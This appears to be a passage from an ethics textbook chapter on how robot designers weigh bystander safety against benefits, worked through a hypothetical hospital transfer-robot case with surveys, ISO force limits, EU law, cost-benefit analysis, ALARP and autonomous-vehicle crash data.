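But the result depends heavily on how the designers count objections. Suppose the hospital system in the transfer-robot case surveys all 10,000 nurses and 100,000 bystanders, and rules out any design to which 10 per cent of the respondents strongly object. Nurses make up only 9.1 per cent of the respondents, so they could not block Slow on their own, even if every nurse strongly objected to it because it prevents the fewest back injuries. Bystanders could block Fast if 11 per cent of them strongly objected. If the hospital system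 applied the same cut-off within each group instead, 1,000 nurses would be enough to block Slow. This second method gives a nurse's objection ten times the influence of a bystander's, and the survey can't show which method is right.

The method can also rule out every option. With a low enough cut-off, some people will object strongly to each of the robots, and others will object just as strongly to having no robots. Cociancig and Heuer (2026), in *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, report that when values contradict each other, Friedman and Hendry recommend concentrating on actions that people can share or pausing until people reach a consensus. A pause isn't neutral, because nurses would go on injuring their backs in the meantime.

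### What a large survey can and cannot show

A much larger sample would remove some of the doubts about who took part. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 743 people who matched the United States population on several characteristics, 755 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, and 175 people who worked on artificial intelligence (AI). Removing inattentive respondents left 516, 607 and 140. The survey predates ChatGPT, so its percentages record what people thought before most of them had used such a system, but it still helps show what surveys of this kind can measure.

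Respondents chose the five most important values for AI systems from a list of 12. In the representative sample, 76 per cent included safety, and more than 60 per cent included performance, privacy and accountability. The practitioners were less likely to choose safety and performance, and more likely to choose fairness, dignity and inclusiveness. They were also more likely to describe themselves as liberal-leaning (52 per cent, compared with 26 per cent of the representative sample), and Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this explained about 27 per cent of the gap over fairness. A design team that relies on its own sense of what matters may therefore be relying on its members' political views without noticing.

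Jakesch and colleagues also asked which of two conflicting values developers should put first. Most respondents preferred safety to autonomy and to transparency. The conflicts did not include safety against performance, the one robot designers face most often. Even if they had, the answers would have shown only which value respondents put first, not how much of one they would give up for the other. Someone who says safety should come before performance might still accept one more bruised visitor to spare a thousand nurses a back injury. To find a weight, a researcher would have to ask how many prevented back injuries would justify one more collision injury, and tell respondents how serious each injury was.

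Context also changed people's answers. Respondents preferred performance to fairness in a system that diagnoses disease, but fairness to performance in one that approves loans. This difference is sensible, and it means a designer can't take a weight from one machine and apply it to another. Jakesch and colleagues warn that consensus alone may not justify practical requirements. They suggest that guidelines could instead ask developers to justify any choice that goes against a widely held preference. Public opinion would then determine which choices need justification, but developers would have to base the justification on something else.

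### Why a preference is not yet a reason

Even if a perfect survey found that people on average regarded one collision injury as equal to three back injuries, the designer could still ask whether they were right. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits raised this objection to value-sensitive design in 2010, and Jacobs and Huldtgren discuss it in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments* (2018). If designers let stakeholders' views settle what they ought to build, they move from what people do value to what people should value, and no survey can justify that step. Manders-Huits adds that value-sensitive design cannot distinguish genuine moral values from "mere preferences, wishes, and whims".

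If 11 per cent of bystanders in the transfer-robot case strongly object to Fast, some may have studied the collision figures, while others may dislike the robot's colour or resent the hospital's management. Value dams and flows would count all these objections equally. Stakeholders can also misunderstand a machine. Manders-Huits imagines an online system that advises patients with aneurysms, many of whom tell researchers that it threatens their autonomy. They may mean that they can't see how it reaches its advice, or that nobody has told them about other treatments. A percentage doesn't distinguish these complaints or show whether they are well founded.

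One reply is that people's wishes sometimes matter morally in their own right. If a patient does not want a robot to lift her, the hospital has a reason not to use one, whether or not she can defend her view. This reply is good where the decision concerns the person's own body or plans, but weaker where people are weighing harm to someone else. A visitor's opinion that a nurse's back injury is minor doesn't make it minor, and the nurse is in a better position to know.

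Stakeholders can give reasons as well as preferences. If a nurse explains that a strained back ended a colleague's career, the designer learns something about how bad the injury is, and the argument no longer depends on how many nurses agree. Manders-Huits therefore wants this part of the method to be a discussion in which people question one another's views, not just a survey. But a discussion can end in disagreement, and then the designer still needs a basis for choosing.

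### Adding an ethical theory

*Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* lists the lack of any justification for trade-offs among the three most prominent challenges to value-sensitive design. Jacobs and Huldtgren think that designers should meet it by adopting an ethical theory, and they consider three sorts:

- **Top-down theories** apply a very general principle to each case, such as maximising overall welfare. Jacobs and Huldtgren think such principles are often too abstract to say what to do.
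- **Bottom-up approaches** compare a new case with older cases on which people already agree. A designer who does this still needs a principle to say which similarities matter, and may leave it unstated.
- **Mid-level theories** start from several principles for a particular field, each of which holds unless an equal or stronger one conflicts with it. Principlism, the best-known theory of this kind in medical ethics, combines respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice.

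Jacobs and Huldtgren favour mid-level theories, whose principles people can often agree on even when they disagree about the foundations of ethics. This is useful in a team of engineers, nurses and managers. Designers can also make the principles specific enough for engineers to build from by spelling out where, when, how and to whom they apply. For example, "avoid harm" might become "a transfer robot must not enter a corridor at full speed during visiting hours".

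Two specific rules can still conflict, and designers then have to balance them. Jacobs and Huldtgren acknowledge the criticism that different people do this very differently. In the transfer-robot case, avoiding harm supports Slow and doing good supports Fast, and principlism does not determine how many prevented back injuries make up for a collision. Ethical theories that agree on the principles may also disagree on the weights the designer needs. A utilitarian, who wants the best total outcome, and a Kantian, who puts duties to each person first, can both accept that a robot should not hurt visitors, but they may disagree about whether 30 fewer injured nurses a year would justify 14 more injured visitors.

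A mid-level theory is still better than none. It rules out whims such as a dislike of the robot's colour, which falls under none of the principles, and it requires the team to say which considerations it counted. Jacobs and Huldtgren want designers to state their principles at the start of a project and keep to them. This matters because they also let designers choose the theory, and a team that chose after seeing the results could pick whichever theory favoured the robot it already preferred. The review *Ethics and Values in Design* notes that some who call for a moral theory do not propose a particular one.

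Others doubt that a theory would help much. Cociancig and Heuer reviewed 37 studies that applied value-sensitive design to AI systems, and only two took their values from an explicit ethical theory. As far as they could tell, the only practical effect of using a theory was to replace the usual list of values with another list and an order of priority. They would let researchers choose the theory, provided that they are open about it. *Imaginative Value Sensitive Design* (2018) goes further and argues that theories based on moral rules work well in typical cases but fail in unusual ones, which new technologies tend to produce. It proposes using moral imagination instead, which is the ability to picture how a choice would affect different people and to extend familiar ideas to unfamiliar cases. A designer who vividly imagines both a frail visitor's fall and a nurse's back injury will probably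 decide better than one who doesn't, but two such designers could still disagree about which robot to build.

Designers could also add a theory made for the field. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* describes Aimee van Wynsberghe's version of value-sensitive design for healthcare robots, which draws on care ethics and close study of the setting, the practice and the people involved. The underlying assumption seems to be that enough moral guidance and enough detail will resolve any conflict. They would certainly resolve some, such as a dispute over speed that disappears once the designers learn that lifts rarely take place during visiting hours, but not necessarily a conflict that remains when everyone has the same facts.

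### The engineer's duty to the public

Professional codes seem to offer a firmer answer. The first fundamental duty in the US National Society of Professional Engineers' code is to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". The code of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, to which many roboticists belong, has a nearly identical clause.

"Paramount" can't mean that safety has lexical priority, because that would rule out even Slow, along with cars and lifts. The clause also lists health and welfare alongside safety, without ranking the three. Slow is better for bystanders' safety and Fast is better for nurses' health, so a supporter of either could cite the clause.

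The code doesn't define "the public", so a supporter of Slow might answer that it excludes nurses because they are workers. The philosopher Michael Davis has proposed that the public consists of people whose lack of information, technical knowledge or time to deliberate leaves them vulnerable to an engineer's power. Patients and visitors clearly qualify. Nurses probably do too, because they know how to operate the robot but not how its software might fail. On this reading, the clause protects both groups but doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other.

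The clause does give a definite answer to a different question, which is what an engineer should do when public safety conflicts with the interests of an employer or client. If a manager overrules an engineer's judgement in a way that endangers life or property, the code requires the engineer to notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. Suppose the manufacturer wanted to sell Fast with a brochure that put its collision injuries at 6 a year when the engineers had estimated 20. The engineers could not justify going along with it by citing the sales it would bring.

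Davis sees a code as an agreement among members of a profession. An engineer who refuses a dangerous order is in a stronger position if every other engineer would refuse it too, so each has a reason to keep the agreement. This explains well why engineers should follow their code. But the agreement would not make a weight correct, even if the code contained one, because nurses and bystanders were not parties to it.

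How much designers rely on guidance from outside their team depends partly on how unusual the design is. In the projects that Anke van Gorp followed, teams working on conventional designs relied on legislation, technical codes and standards, while teams whose designs broke with established ones relied mainly on their own norms. *Ethics and Values in Design* summarises a report by Manders-Huits and Michael Zimmer on two attempts to bring ethical expertise into technical design teams. The attempts ran into problems with competing values, the role of the person meant to speak up for values, and how to justify the chosen set of values.

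Researchers who deliberately use value-sensitive design have similar problems. Of the 37 studies that Cociancig and Heuer reviewed, 21 carried out all three investigations, but only one reported repeating any of them. Few used an explicit method to resolve tensions between values. The researchers often translated values into technical requirements without justifying the translation, although others were possible. In projects like these, an engineer sets the weights during translation, for example by deciding that "safety" means a certain maximum speed.

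### How pain became a speed limit

Safety standards do contain numbers. In 2016 ISO published ISO/TS 15066, a specification for collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people. It limits how hard such a robot may press or strike each part of a person's body. ISO incorporated this material into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots.

The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a small, flat metal surface against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which each person began to feel pain. The ISO committee set the limit for each point at the 75th percentile of the recorded values. The force limits come from a review of 188 earlier sources and are meant to keep contact below the level that could cause a minor injury such as a bruise. Both sets of limits apply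 when a robot traps part of the body. For a brief blow from which the person can recoil, the committee doubled them for most parts of the body.

For the chest, the force limit is 140 newtons if the robot traps the person and 280 newtons for a brief blow. The arm in the earlier collision example, which struck the chest with about 224 newtons at 0.5 metres per second, would meet the limit for a brief blow. It could move at up to 280/√(8 × 25,000), or about 0.63 metres per second, without exceeding that limit. The contact area would also have to be large enough to satisfy the pressure limit.

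Measurements could show when people feel pain or bruise, but the committee had to decide how much pain to allow. At the 75th percentile, about three-quarters of the volunteers had begun to feel pain. Choosing the 25th percentile would have protected more people but made robots slower. The committee could also have forbidden contact altogether, as a cage does, or allowed bruises so that robots could move faster. It evidently thought that occasional mild pain was acceptable if it let robots work beside people.

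That judgement is easier to defend in a factory than in a hospital. The volunteers were healthy adults, as most factory workers are. Hospital patients may have thin skin, brittle bones or fresh wounds, and a force that only hurts a healthy adult could injure them badly. Factory workers are also trained and paid, unlike hospital visitors. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and would not directly govern a patient lift, but a manufacturer might well borrow its figures because there are few others.

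The limits also differ from weights in two ways. First, they restrict how hard a robot may hit someone but not how often. If every blow from Slow, Medium and Fast stayed within the limits, all three would pass, even if Fast hit people ten times as often. Second, the limits are the same whatever the robot is for. A machine that folds towels may press as hard on someone's chest as one that saves nurses from back injuries. A single limit is easier to test and enforce, but anyone who thinks greater benefits can justify greater risks will find it too strict for some robots and too lenient for others.

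ISO/TS 15066 was stricter about the head, directing designers to prevent contact with the face, skull and other sensitive areas wherever reasonably practicable. Designers still have to judge how much effort is enough, as they do under the general principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable.

### The order of protective measures

Most machines have no table of permitted forces, so designers follow a general procedure, which ISO sets out in ISO 12100. They identify the hazards, estimate the risks and then reduce them in a fixed order:

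1. Remove the hazard or reduce the risk through the design itself, for example with a lighter arm or a weaker motor.
2. Add guards and other protective devices, such as a sensor that stops the arm when someone comes close.
3. Inform users about the risks that remain, through warnings, instructions and training.

The order reflects how dependable each measure is, since a sensor can fail and a tired nurse may ignore a warning. It therefore favours the inherently safe version of Medium over the one that relies on a camera and software. It also stops a manufacturer from just putting a warning label on a hazard that would be cheap to remove.

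The order doesn't determine when a designer can stop reducing risk. ISO 12100 calls for risk reduction that at least meets legal requirements and takes account of the state of the art. In the European Union, a manufacturer can usually show that a machine meets the law by following harmonised standards, which the EU has recognised for that purpose. A designer who asks how safe is safe enough can thus be referred from the standard to the law and back again. A guide that ISO wrote with the International Electrotechnical Commission avoids this circularity by defining tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". To apply that definition, the designer again has to find out what people value, which is difficult.

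The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006, requires manufacturers to take measures in a similar order. They must eliminate hazards or, where they cannot, reduce the risks as far as possible, then add protection against the remaining risks, and finally inform users. They must also consider the psychological stress that working with a machine may cause, which gives people's fear of a robot some legal standing. Taken literally, "as far as possible" would give safety lexical priority and rule out any robot that moves. The 2006 directive said that manufacturers should apply its requirements with discernment, taking account of the state of the art and of technical and economic requirements. This permits some weighing of safety against cost but does not specify the weights.

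The EU's Medical Device Regulation would probably matter more for the hospital robots, since ordinary patient hoists count as medical devices and a robot that does the same job might too. The regulation requires that a device's risks be acceptable "when weighed against the benefits to the patient". This test does weigh benefits against harms, but it includes only the patient's benefits, and the main benefit in the transfer-robot case goes to nurses. A designer who treated it as a complete moral test would have to leave out the 60, 90 or 120 back injuries that the robots prevent. Legislators had good reason to focus on patients in a law about medical devices, but that is no reason to think that nurses' injuries don't matter.

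### Robots that fall over when they stop

Safety engineers have long relied on the emergency stop. If a robot arm on a fixed base endangers someone, a button or sensor cuts its power, and brakes hold it still. A two-legged humanoid robot may fall if it loses power, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Keeping the motors running lets it stay upright, but it can still strike someone. Having the robot crouch before it loses power may be safer than either option, although crouching takes time.

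ISO's industrial robot standard developed around machines that stay in place when they stop. In 2025 ISO was preparing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. Agility Robotics' Digit 5 (September 2026) is one such robot. Agility, which makes humanoids for warehouses and factories, kept earlier versions of Digit in areas that people did not enter while the robot was working. Like the cages traditionally used for industrial robots, this keeps people and robots apart, which gives up much of the point of building a robot that can walk wherever people do.

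Before a robot like Digit 5 can work among people, someone has to decide what it should do when a person comes too close. Engineers can measure how often it falls and how hard it lands, but they also have to compare the risk of a rare, heavy fall with that of more frequent, lighter blows from moving limbs. A standards committee can make that comparison for the whole industry, using evidence from several manufacturers. Until it does, each manufacturer has to make it for its own robot and can't cite an agreed limit to defend its choice.

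### What authority each source has

Nurses, patients and visitors have the strongest authority on how an injury affects their own lives and on what others may do to their bodies. If nurses report that back injuries often end careers, a designer who had treated those injuries as minor should give them more weight. All three groups have less authority on how much someone else's injury matters. A fair vote or negotiation between them might give the weights a democratic legitimacy that a designer can't get by averaging opinions from a survey.

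A professional code binds the engineers who accept it and gives them a firm reason to put public safety ahead of their employer's profits. It can rule out a misleading brochure or a cheaper brake that the engineers know to be dangerous, but it can't resolve a conflict between the interests of two members of the public.

The law binds every manufacturer that sells in its territory, and manufacturers have moral as well as legal reasons to obey it. A common minimum prevents a careless firm from gaining an advantage over a careful one, and it lets hospitals know what to expect. Standards are voluntary in themselves, but a standards committee usually has more accident data and expertise than a single design team, so a designer needs a good argument to depart from the committee's limits. Stricter limits are easier to justify than looser ones, for instance because the people near the robot are frailer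 than the Mainz volunteers.

Compliance with safety standards still leaves manufacturers many choices. If Medium and Fast both meet every standard, the manufacturer may lawfully sell either, and a nurse and a visitor could reasonably disagree about which it should sell. The manufacturer would still have to explain to whichever of them objected why 30 fewer injured nurses a year do or don't justify 14 more injured bystanders.

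## What weights follow from adding up benefits and harms?

Consequentialists judge a choice by how good or bad its outcome is, so they would answer the nurse and the visitor by comparing results. Utilitarianism, the best-known version, adds up everyone's welfare and counts each person equally. On this view, safety and capability each count for as much as the good they do or the harm they prevent, so their weights change with the setting. For example, good brakes matter a great deal on a robot that works among frail patients but hardly at all on one in an empty warehouse.

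### Break-even values in the transfer-robot case

If one collision injury counts as w back injuries, a design's net benefit is the number of back injuries it prevents minus w times the number of collision injuries it causes. This is 60 − 2w for Slow, 90 − 6w for Medium and 120 − 20w for Fast.

Medium and Fast tie when 90 − 6w = 120 − 20w, which gives w = 30/14, or about 2.1. Slow and Medium tie when w = 30/4, or 7.5. Fast is best when w is below about 2.1, Medium when it is between 2.1 and 7.5, and Slow when it is above 7.5. Above 30, even Slow does more harm than good, so the hospital system should not use the robots.

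| w | Slow | Medium | Fast | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 84 | 100 | Fast |
| 5 | 50 | 60 | 20 | Medium |
| 10 | 40 | 30 | −80 | Slow |
| 40 | −20 | −150 | −680 | No robots |

The manufacturer doesn't need a precise value of w. Someone who thinks a collision injury is three times as bad as a back injury and someone who thinks it is seven times as bad can both recommend Medium. Choosing the wrong option near a break-even value also makes little difference. At w = 2, for example, Fast beats Medium by only 80 to 78.

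A designer may be much less certain than that. Suppose w is equally likely to be 1 or 10. Fast is best if w is 1 and Slow is best if w is 10, but the designer has to choose before finding out which it is. Each robot's net benefit changes in a straight line with w, so its expected net benefit depends only on the average w, 5.5. At that value Slow scores 49, Medium 57 and Fast 10. Medium is therefore the best choice, even though the designer knows that one of the other robots will turn out to have been better.

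### What evidence could fix w?

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, estimates what injuries cost society on average, including a sum for the victim's lost quality of life. In HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, an injury that keeps someone off work for a week or more costs £45,600, and one with a shorter absence costs £1,300. Work-related ill health costs £51,100 if the absence lasts a week or more. A bad back could count as an injury or as ill health, depending on whether one lift or years of lifting caused it.

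If both kinds of injury in the transfer-robot case mean a long absence, and the back injuries count as ill health, w is about 0.9 and Fast is best. If the back injuries mean long absences and the collision injuries short ones, w drops to about 0.03. If the collision injuries mean long absences and the back injuries short ones, w is about 35 and the hospital system shouldn't use the robots at all. So the same official price list can support either Fast or no robots, depending on how severe the injuries are.

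Absence from work is also a poor measure for bystanders, since a retired patient has no job to be absent from. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives older values that sort injuries by pain and recovery. In 2003 prices, it values a permanently incapacitating injury at £207,200, a serious injury with full recovery in three or four months at £20,500, and cuts and bruises at £300. Only the ratios matter here. If every back injury and every collision injury is serious in this sense, w is 1. A collision that permanently incapacitates someone counts about ten times as much as one that causes a serious injury. Medium overtakes Fast once about 13 per cent of collision injuries are permanently incapacitating and the rest serious, and Slow overtakes Medium at about 71 per cent.

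Much of the disagreement about w is therefore a question of fact. Engineers and doctors can investigate whether the robot usually bruises a healthy visitor or breaks an elderly patient's hip, though not quickly. At Medium's rate, a trial with 50 robots would produce about one collision injury every three years, so the first evidence would have to come from crash tests and records of similar machines. The tenfold ratio between permanent and serious injuries, however, is a judgement about how bad each is.

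### Putting a price on risk

Cost-benefit analysis extends this method to effects of every kind by expressing them all in money and comparing the totals. In the transfer-robot case, injuries don't need to be converted to money if they are the only effects, but they do once the manufacturer considers a more expensive sensor.

Economists usually price an effect by what people are willing to pay for it. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average, one fewer of them would die. Economists call that total the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. This figure applies to small reductions in many people's risk and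 not to certain death, since hardly anyone would accept $14.2 million to die.

HSE's figure for a fatal injury at work, £2,264,000, is several times lower than the American figure, even after currency conversion. The American figure relies on studies of the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs, the British one goes back to surveys, and Americans are richer on average, so the gap doesn't imply that British lives are worth less. Officials within one country also disagree. In 2023 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed using twice the adult value for children. A Federal Register notice (2026) about withdrawing that approach cites the economist Kip Viscusi's objection that there was "no sound rationale" for it.

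Willingness to pay is an imperfect guide to welfare because it depends on wealth. A rich visitor would pay more than a poor one to avoid the same broken wrist, though it would hurt them both equally. Government analysts generally reduce this problem by using one average value for everyone, which already departs from what individuals would pay and comes closer to counting their welfare equally.

The weight also depends on which question the analyst asks. People usually demand more money to give something up than they would pay to obtain it, partly because their income limits what they can pay but not what they can demand. An analyst could ask bystanders what they would pay to have Slow in the corridors instead of Medium, or what they would want in return for accepting Medium. If the first question gave a w of 3 and the second a w of 9, the first would favour Medium and the second Slow. Choosing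 between the questions seems to require a view on whether bystanders already have a claim to the safer corridor. A consequentialist can avoid the problem by treating both answers as rough evidence about welfare and looking directly at how the injuries affect people's lives.

Analysts also discount future effects, giving them less weight the later they come. HSE's *Annex 1*, an analysis of changes to accident reporting, uses rates of 1.5 per cent a year for health and 3.5 per cent for everything else. At 1.5 per cent, preventing a back injury in 20 years' time counts 0.74 times as much as preventing one now. Discounting can affect the choice of robot because back injuries often develop over years of lifting, whereas collisions begin on the first day. If the benefit to nurses' backs came 20 years after the collisions, the break-even values would fall from 2.1 and 7.5 to about 1.6 and 5.6.

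There are good reasons to discount money, since it earns interest and an extra pound will probably matter less to richer people in the future. Neither reason applies to pain, since a back injury in 2046 will hurt as much as one today. Many consequentialists would discount the injury only for the chance that it never happens.

### When safety counts for more than its price

British law often requires employers to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The main precedent is *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that the owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could refuse a precaution only if these were in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) interprets this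 as a bias on the side of safety, which should grow with the risk. HSE has no formula for the bias, but says in its checklist that a factor above 10 is unlikely.

The checklist illustrates this with a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Eliminating the risk would be worth £9,283 at HSE's prices. With a factor of 10, the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000. Now suppose a better sensor would reduce Medium's collision injuries from 6 to 2 a year without slowing it down. Avoiding those four injuries, at £45,600 each, is worth £182,400 a year. A plain cost-benefit analysis would reject a sensor that cost £400,000 a year, but a bias factor of 3 would require it.

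In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE combines this weighing with limits on the risk to any individual. It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as normally unacceptable whatever the benefits, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. People may tolerate a risk between these levels for the sake of the benefits, provided it is as low as reasonably practicable. HSE describes the figures as guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite".

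The limits probably wouldn't rule out Fast here either. If one in 40 collision injuries were fatal, Fast would kill a bystander every two years, an average risk of 1 in 200,000 a year for each of the 100,000 people. HSE wants employers to consider the most exposed person as well as the average, but even a long-stay patient would need 20 times the average exposure to reach the limit. The choice between the robots would therefore depend on weighing their benefits against their harms.

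HSE's main practical reason for giving safety more weight than its monetary value is that the comparison of costs and benefits is imprecise, and that errors do more damage where the risk is high. Since an estimate can be too high as well as too low, this reason justifies extra weight only if estimates of harm tend to be too low. They may well be, because analysts leave out failures that nobody has imagined, as Hansson's example of the unsinkable ship illustrates. The employer who does the calculation also has an interest in exaggerating the costs. But HSE warns that relying on worst cases can systematically overstate risks. An analyst who assumes the worst case and then multiplies by 10 allows for the same uncertainty twice.

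HSE gives another reason for a bias toward safety when many people could die at once. People object more to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each, and a disaster also destroys trust in regulators. A consequentialist can accept this reason, because fear and lost trust are bad results, but would prefer to estimate them separately. If they are folded into a general factor, no one can tell how much of the bias is for fear, how much for unknown failures and how much for the employer's self-interest.

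One objection to a bias is that the £93,000 that removes £9,283 worth of risk at the chemical plant might remove ten times as much elsewhere. The objection is serious when a hospital pays, since the money would otherwise treat patients, but weaker when the money would otherwise go to shareholders.

These arguments assume a choice between money and safety, but the choice between Medium and Fast has injuries on both sides. If the designer multiplies the collision injuries by 3, the break-even values fall to about 0.7 and 2.5, and Slow becomes much easier to defend. If a nurses' union multiplies the back injuries by 3 instead, the values rise to about 6.4 and 22.5. Both could say they were leaning towards safety, and a bias against money gives no reason to prefer one group's injuries to another's.

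HSE has a rule for safety measures that transfer risk to other people. If the new risk comes from a different hazard, the employer must reduce it separately, and shouldn't introduce the measure if the remaining risk is greater than the risk it prevents. Fast would pass that last test for any w below 6, because it prevents 120 back injuries and causes 20 collision injuries. At w = 5, however, its net benefit is 20 and Medium's is 60. An employer who compares a robot only with having no robot can therefore approve one that is much worse than another available model.

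ALARP also excludes some benefits that a consequentialist would count. *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems* (Menon and Alexander, 2018) points out that ALARP doesn't consider benefits outside safety. HSE lets employers count their own lost output as a cost of a precaution, but not costs to the public. If a slower robot left patients waiting an hour for a transfer, the employer wouldn't count their discomfort.

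### The cost of waiting for a better machine

Waiting for a safer design also does harm, and some consequentialists conclude that engineers should release an imperfect machine as soon as it does more good than harm. The best-known version of this argument is about cars. In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then head of the US road safety agency, said that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before, and asked how many more would die while everyone waited for perfect automated vehicles.

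RAND's 2017 report *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compares allowing automated cars onto the road once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. In its modelling, the early policy could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. A 10 per cent improvement would save only about 3,500 lives a year, even if automated cars did all the driving. The larger totals depend on the cars coming into wider use and continuing to improve after their release.

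In the transfer-robot case, suppose that w is 3 and that engineers expect to develop an improved Medium, which prevents the same 90 back injuries a year but causes only 2 collision injuries. Its net benefit would be 84 a year, compared with 72 for today's Medium. Buying today's robot and keeping it for ten years yields 720. Waiting three years and then using the improved robot for the remaining seven yields 588. Waiting would be better only if it took less than about 17 months. If the hospital system can buy now and upgrade after three years, the total rises to 804. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when a hospital would be unable to replace an early machine for a long time.

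One difficulty is knowing when a machine has become slightly better than people. Random variation in a count of N independent accidents is roughly √N, so an analyst needs about 400 expected accidents to distinguish a 10 per cent improvement from luck. Human drivers have about four crashes per million miles on one recent measure, so the test would take nearly 100 million miles of driving. The same test using deaths would take more than 30 billion miles, because deaths are much rarer. A regulator would therefore have to allow the cars into wide use before knowing whether they were good enough.

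The model may also understate the harm of early deployment. A shocking accident could turn the public against a technology that would have saved many lives, and a company that can already sell a mediocre machine has less reason to improve it. Menon and Alexander accept that a higher risk now can sometimes be worth a lower risk later, but they want developers to justify this trade-off explicitly and use it only to refine other ways of balancing risks.

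In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, published a study of about 50 million miles driven on public roads by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Over the distance studied, that is about 64 crashes for Waymo, where human drivers would have had about 203. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception.

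Waymo's own figures, from September 2026, are better still. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that over 271 million driverless miles, the company's cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. Waymo puts the reduction at 82 per cent, which implies about 185 such crashes instead of about 1,026. Comparing the two kinds of driver is difficult, however. *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* (Hughes, 2026) points out that crash data on human drivers are easy to obtain, while data on automated vehicles are much harder to sort through.

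Even so, reductions of 68 and 82 per cent are too large to dismiss as a quirk of reporting. They show that more people are hurt when a good machine is adopted slowly, as Kalra and Groves argued. But by the time Waymo's cars had driven far enough to be measured, they were already close to the 75 per cent improvement that the more cautious policy would have required, so the reductions don't show that regulators should have admitted cars that were only 10 per cent better. Waymo's 271 million miles are also still too few to say much about deaths, since human drivers would have had only about three fatal crashes over that distance.

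### Objections to the sum

Hansson's 2007 article on the philosophical problems of cost-benefit analysis treats the method as the only well-developed form of applied consequentialism, and hence as a test of the theory. It discusses ten groups of problems. According to the shorter restatement in *Cost–Benefit Analysis*, the most discussed is incommensurability, which means that gains and losses have no common scale on which to exchange them. But some of the other problems would remain even if every effect had a price.

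An analysis can compare only the options someone puts into it. Suppose ceiling hoists would prevent 80 back injuries a year and hit nobody. Fast would still be best if w were below 2, but the hoists would be best if w were above 2, and Medium and Slow would no longer be best at any value of w. A consequentialist can correctly reply that the analyst should have included the hoists. But robot manufacturers are unlikely to include them, so a hospital should be wary of a calculation that begins with a supplier's product range.

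Some effects arguably shouldn't count at all. A few visitors might pay to have confused patients kept in their rooms so that the robots could run faster. Measured by willingness to pay, that money would count as a benefit. A utilitarian would compare welfare instead, and would find that confinement hurts the patients far more than it pleases the visitors. This gives the right answer, but Hansson objects to counting the visitors' pleasure at all, even as a small benefit that the patients' distress outweighs.

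Hansson also doubts that a value from one setting applies in another. HSE originally borrowed its value for preventing a death from road planning, and it accepts higher values for risks that people particularly dread. A driver's choices may be a poor guide to the right value for a patient who can't get out of a robot's way. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* makes the general counterargument that consistent values lead to better decisions. If a hospital spends £5 million for each death it prevents with safer robots and £1 million for each it prevents through infection control, moving £5 million from the first to the second saves four more lives. This argument is strong when the deaths are equally bad, but it permits different values when the setting makes a harm worse, for example because the victim spends weeks in fear of it.

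The most basic assumption is that a benefit to one person can make up for a harm to another. Hansson considers this morally questionable, although every cost-benefit analysis depends on it. Replacing Medium with Fast avoids 30 injuries and causes 14. The 14 are different people who get nothing in return, but this doesn't change the total. Whether they have a complaint despite the net reduction in injuries depends on the claims of those who bear the risk.

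Consequentialists can reply that refusing to add up harms doesn't protect anyone from them. They also needn't defend every use of money as a measure. Jonathan Wolff calls cost-benefit analysis in its purest form a particularly crude "consequentialism of money", and a consequentialist can agree while still weighing welfare. Railton (1990), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis As A Source Of Information About Welfare*, takes a middle position. He doesn't find the idea of the method outrageous or absurd, and as his title indicates, he treats its results as information about welfare, which leaves room for other moral considerations.

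Another reply is to give extra weight in the sum to people who are worse off. Philosophers call this prioritarianism, and *Environmental cost-benefit analysis* (2008) includes equity among the main concerns of recent work on cost-benefit methods. One method adds up the square roots of people's welfare rather than welfare itself. Suppose a nurse is at 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, a sick patient is at 20, and an injury would lower either one's welfare by 10 points. The nurse's loss counts as √80 − √70, or about 0.58, and the patient's as √20 − √10, or about 1.31. An injury to the patient therefore counts about 2.3 times as much, which is just enough to make Medium better than Fast. If the patient starts at 40 instead, the ratio is only about 1.5 and Fast remains best.

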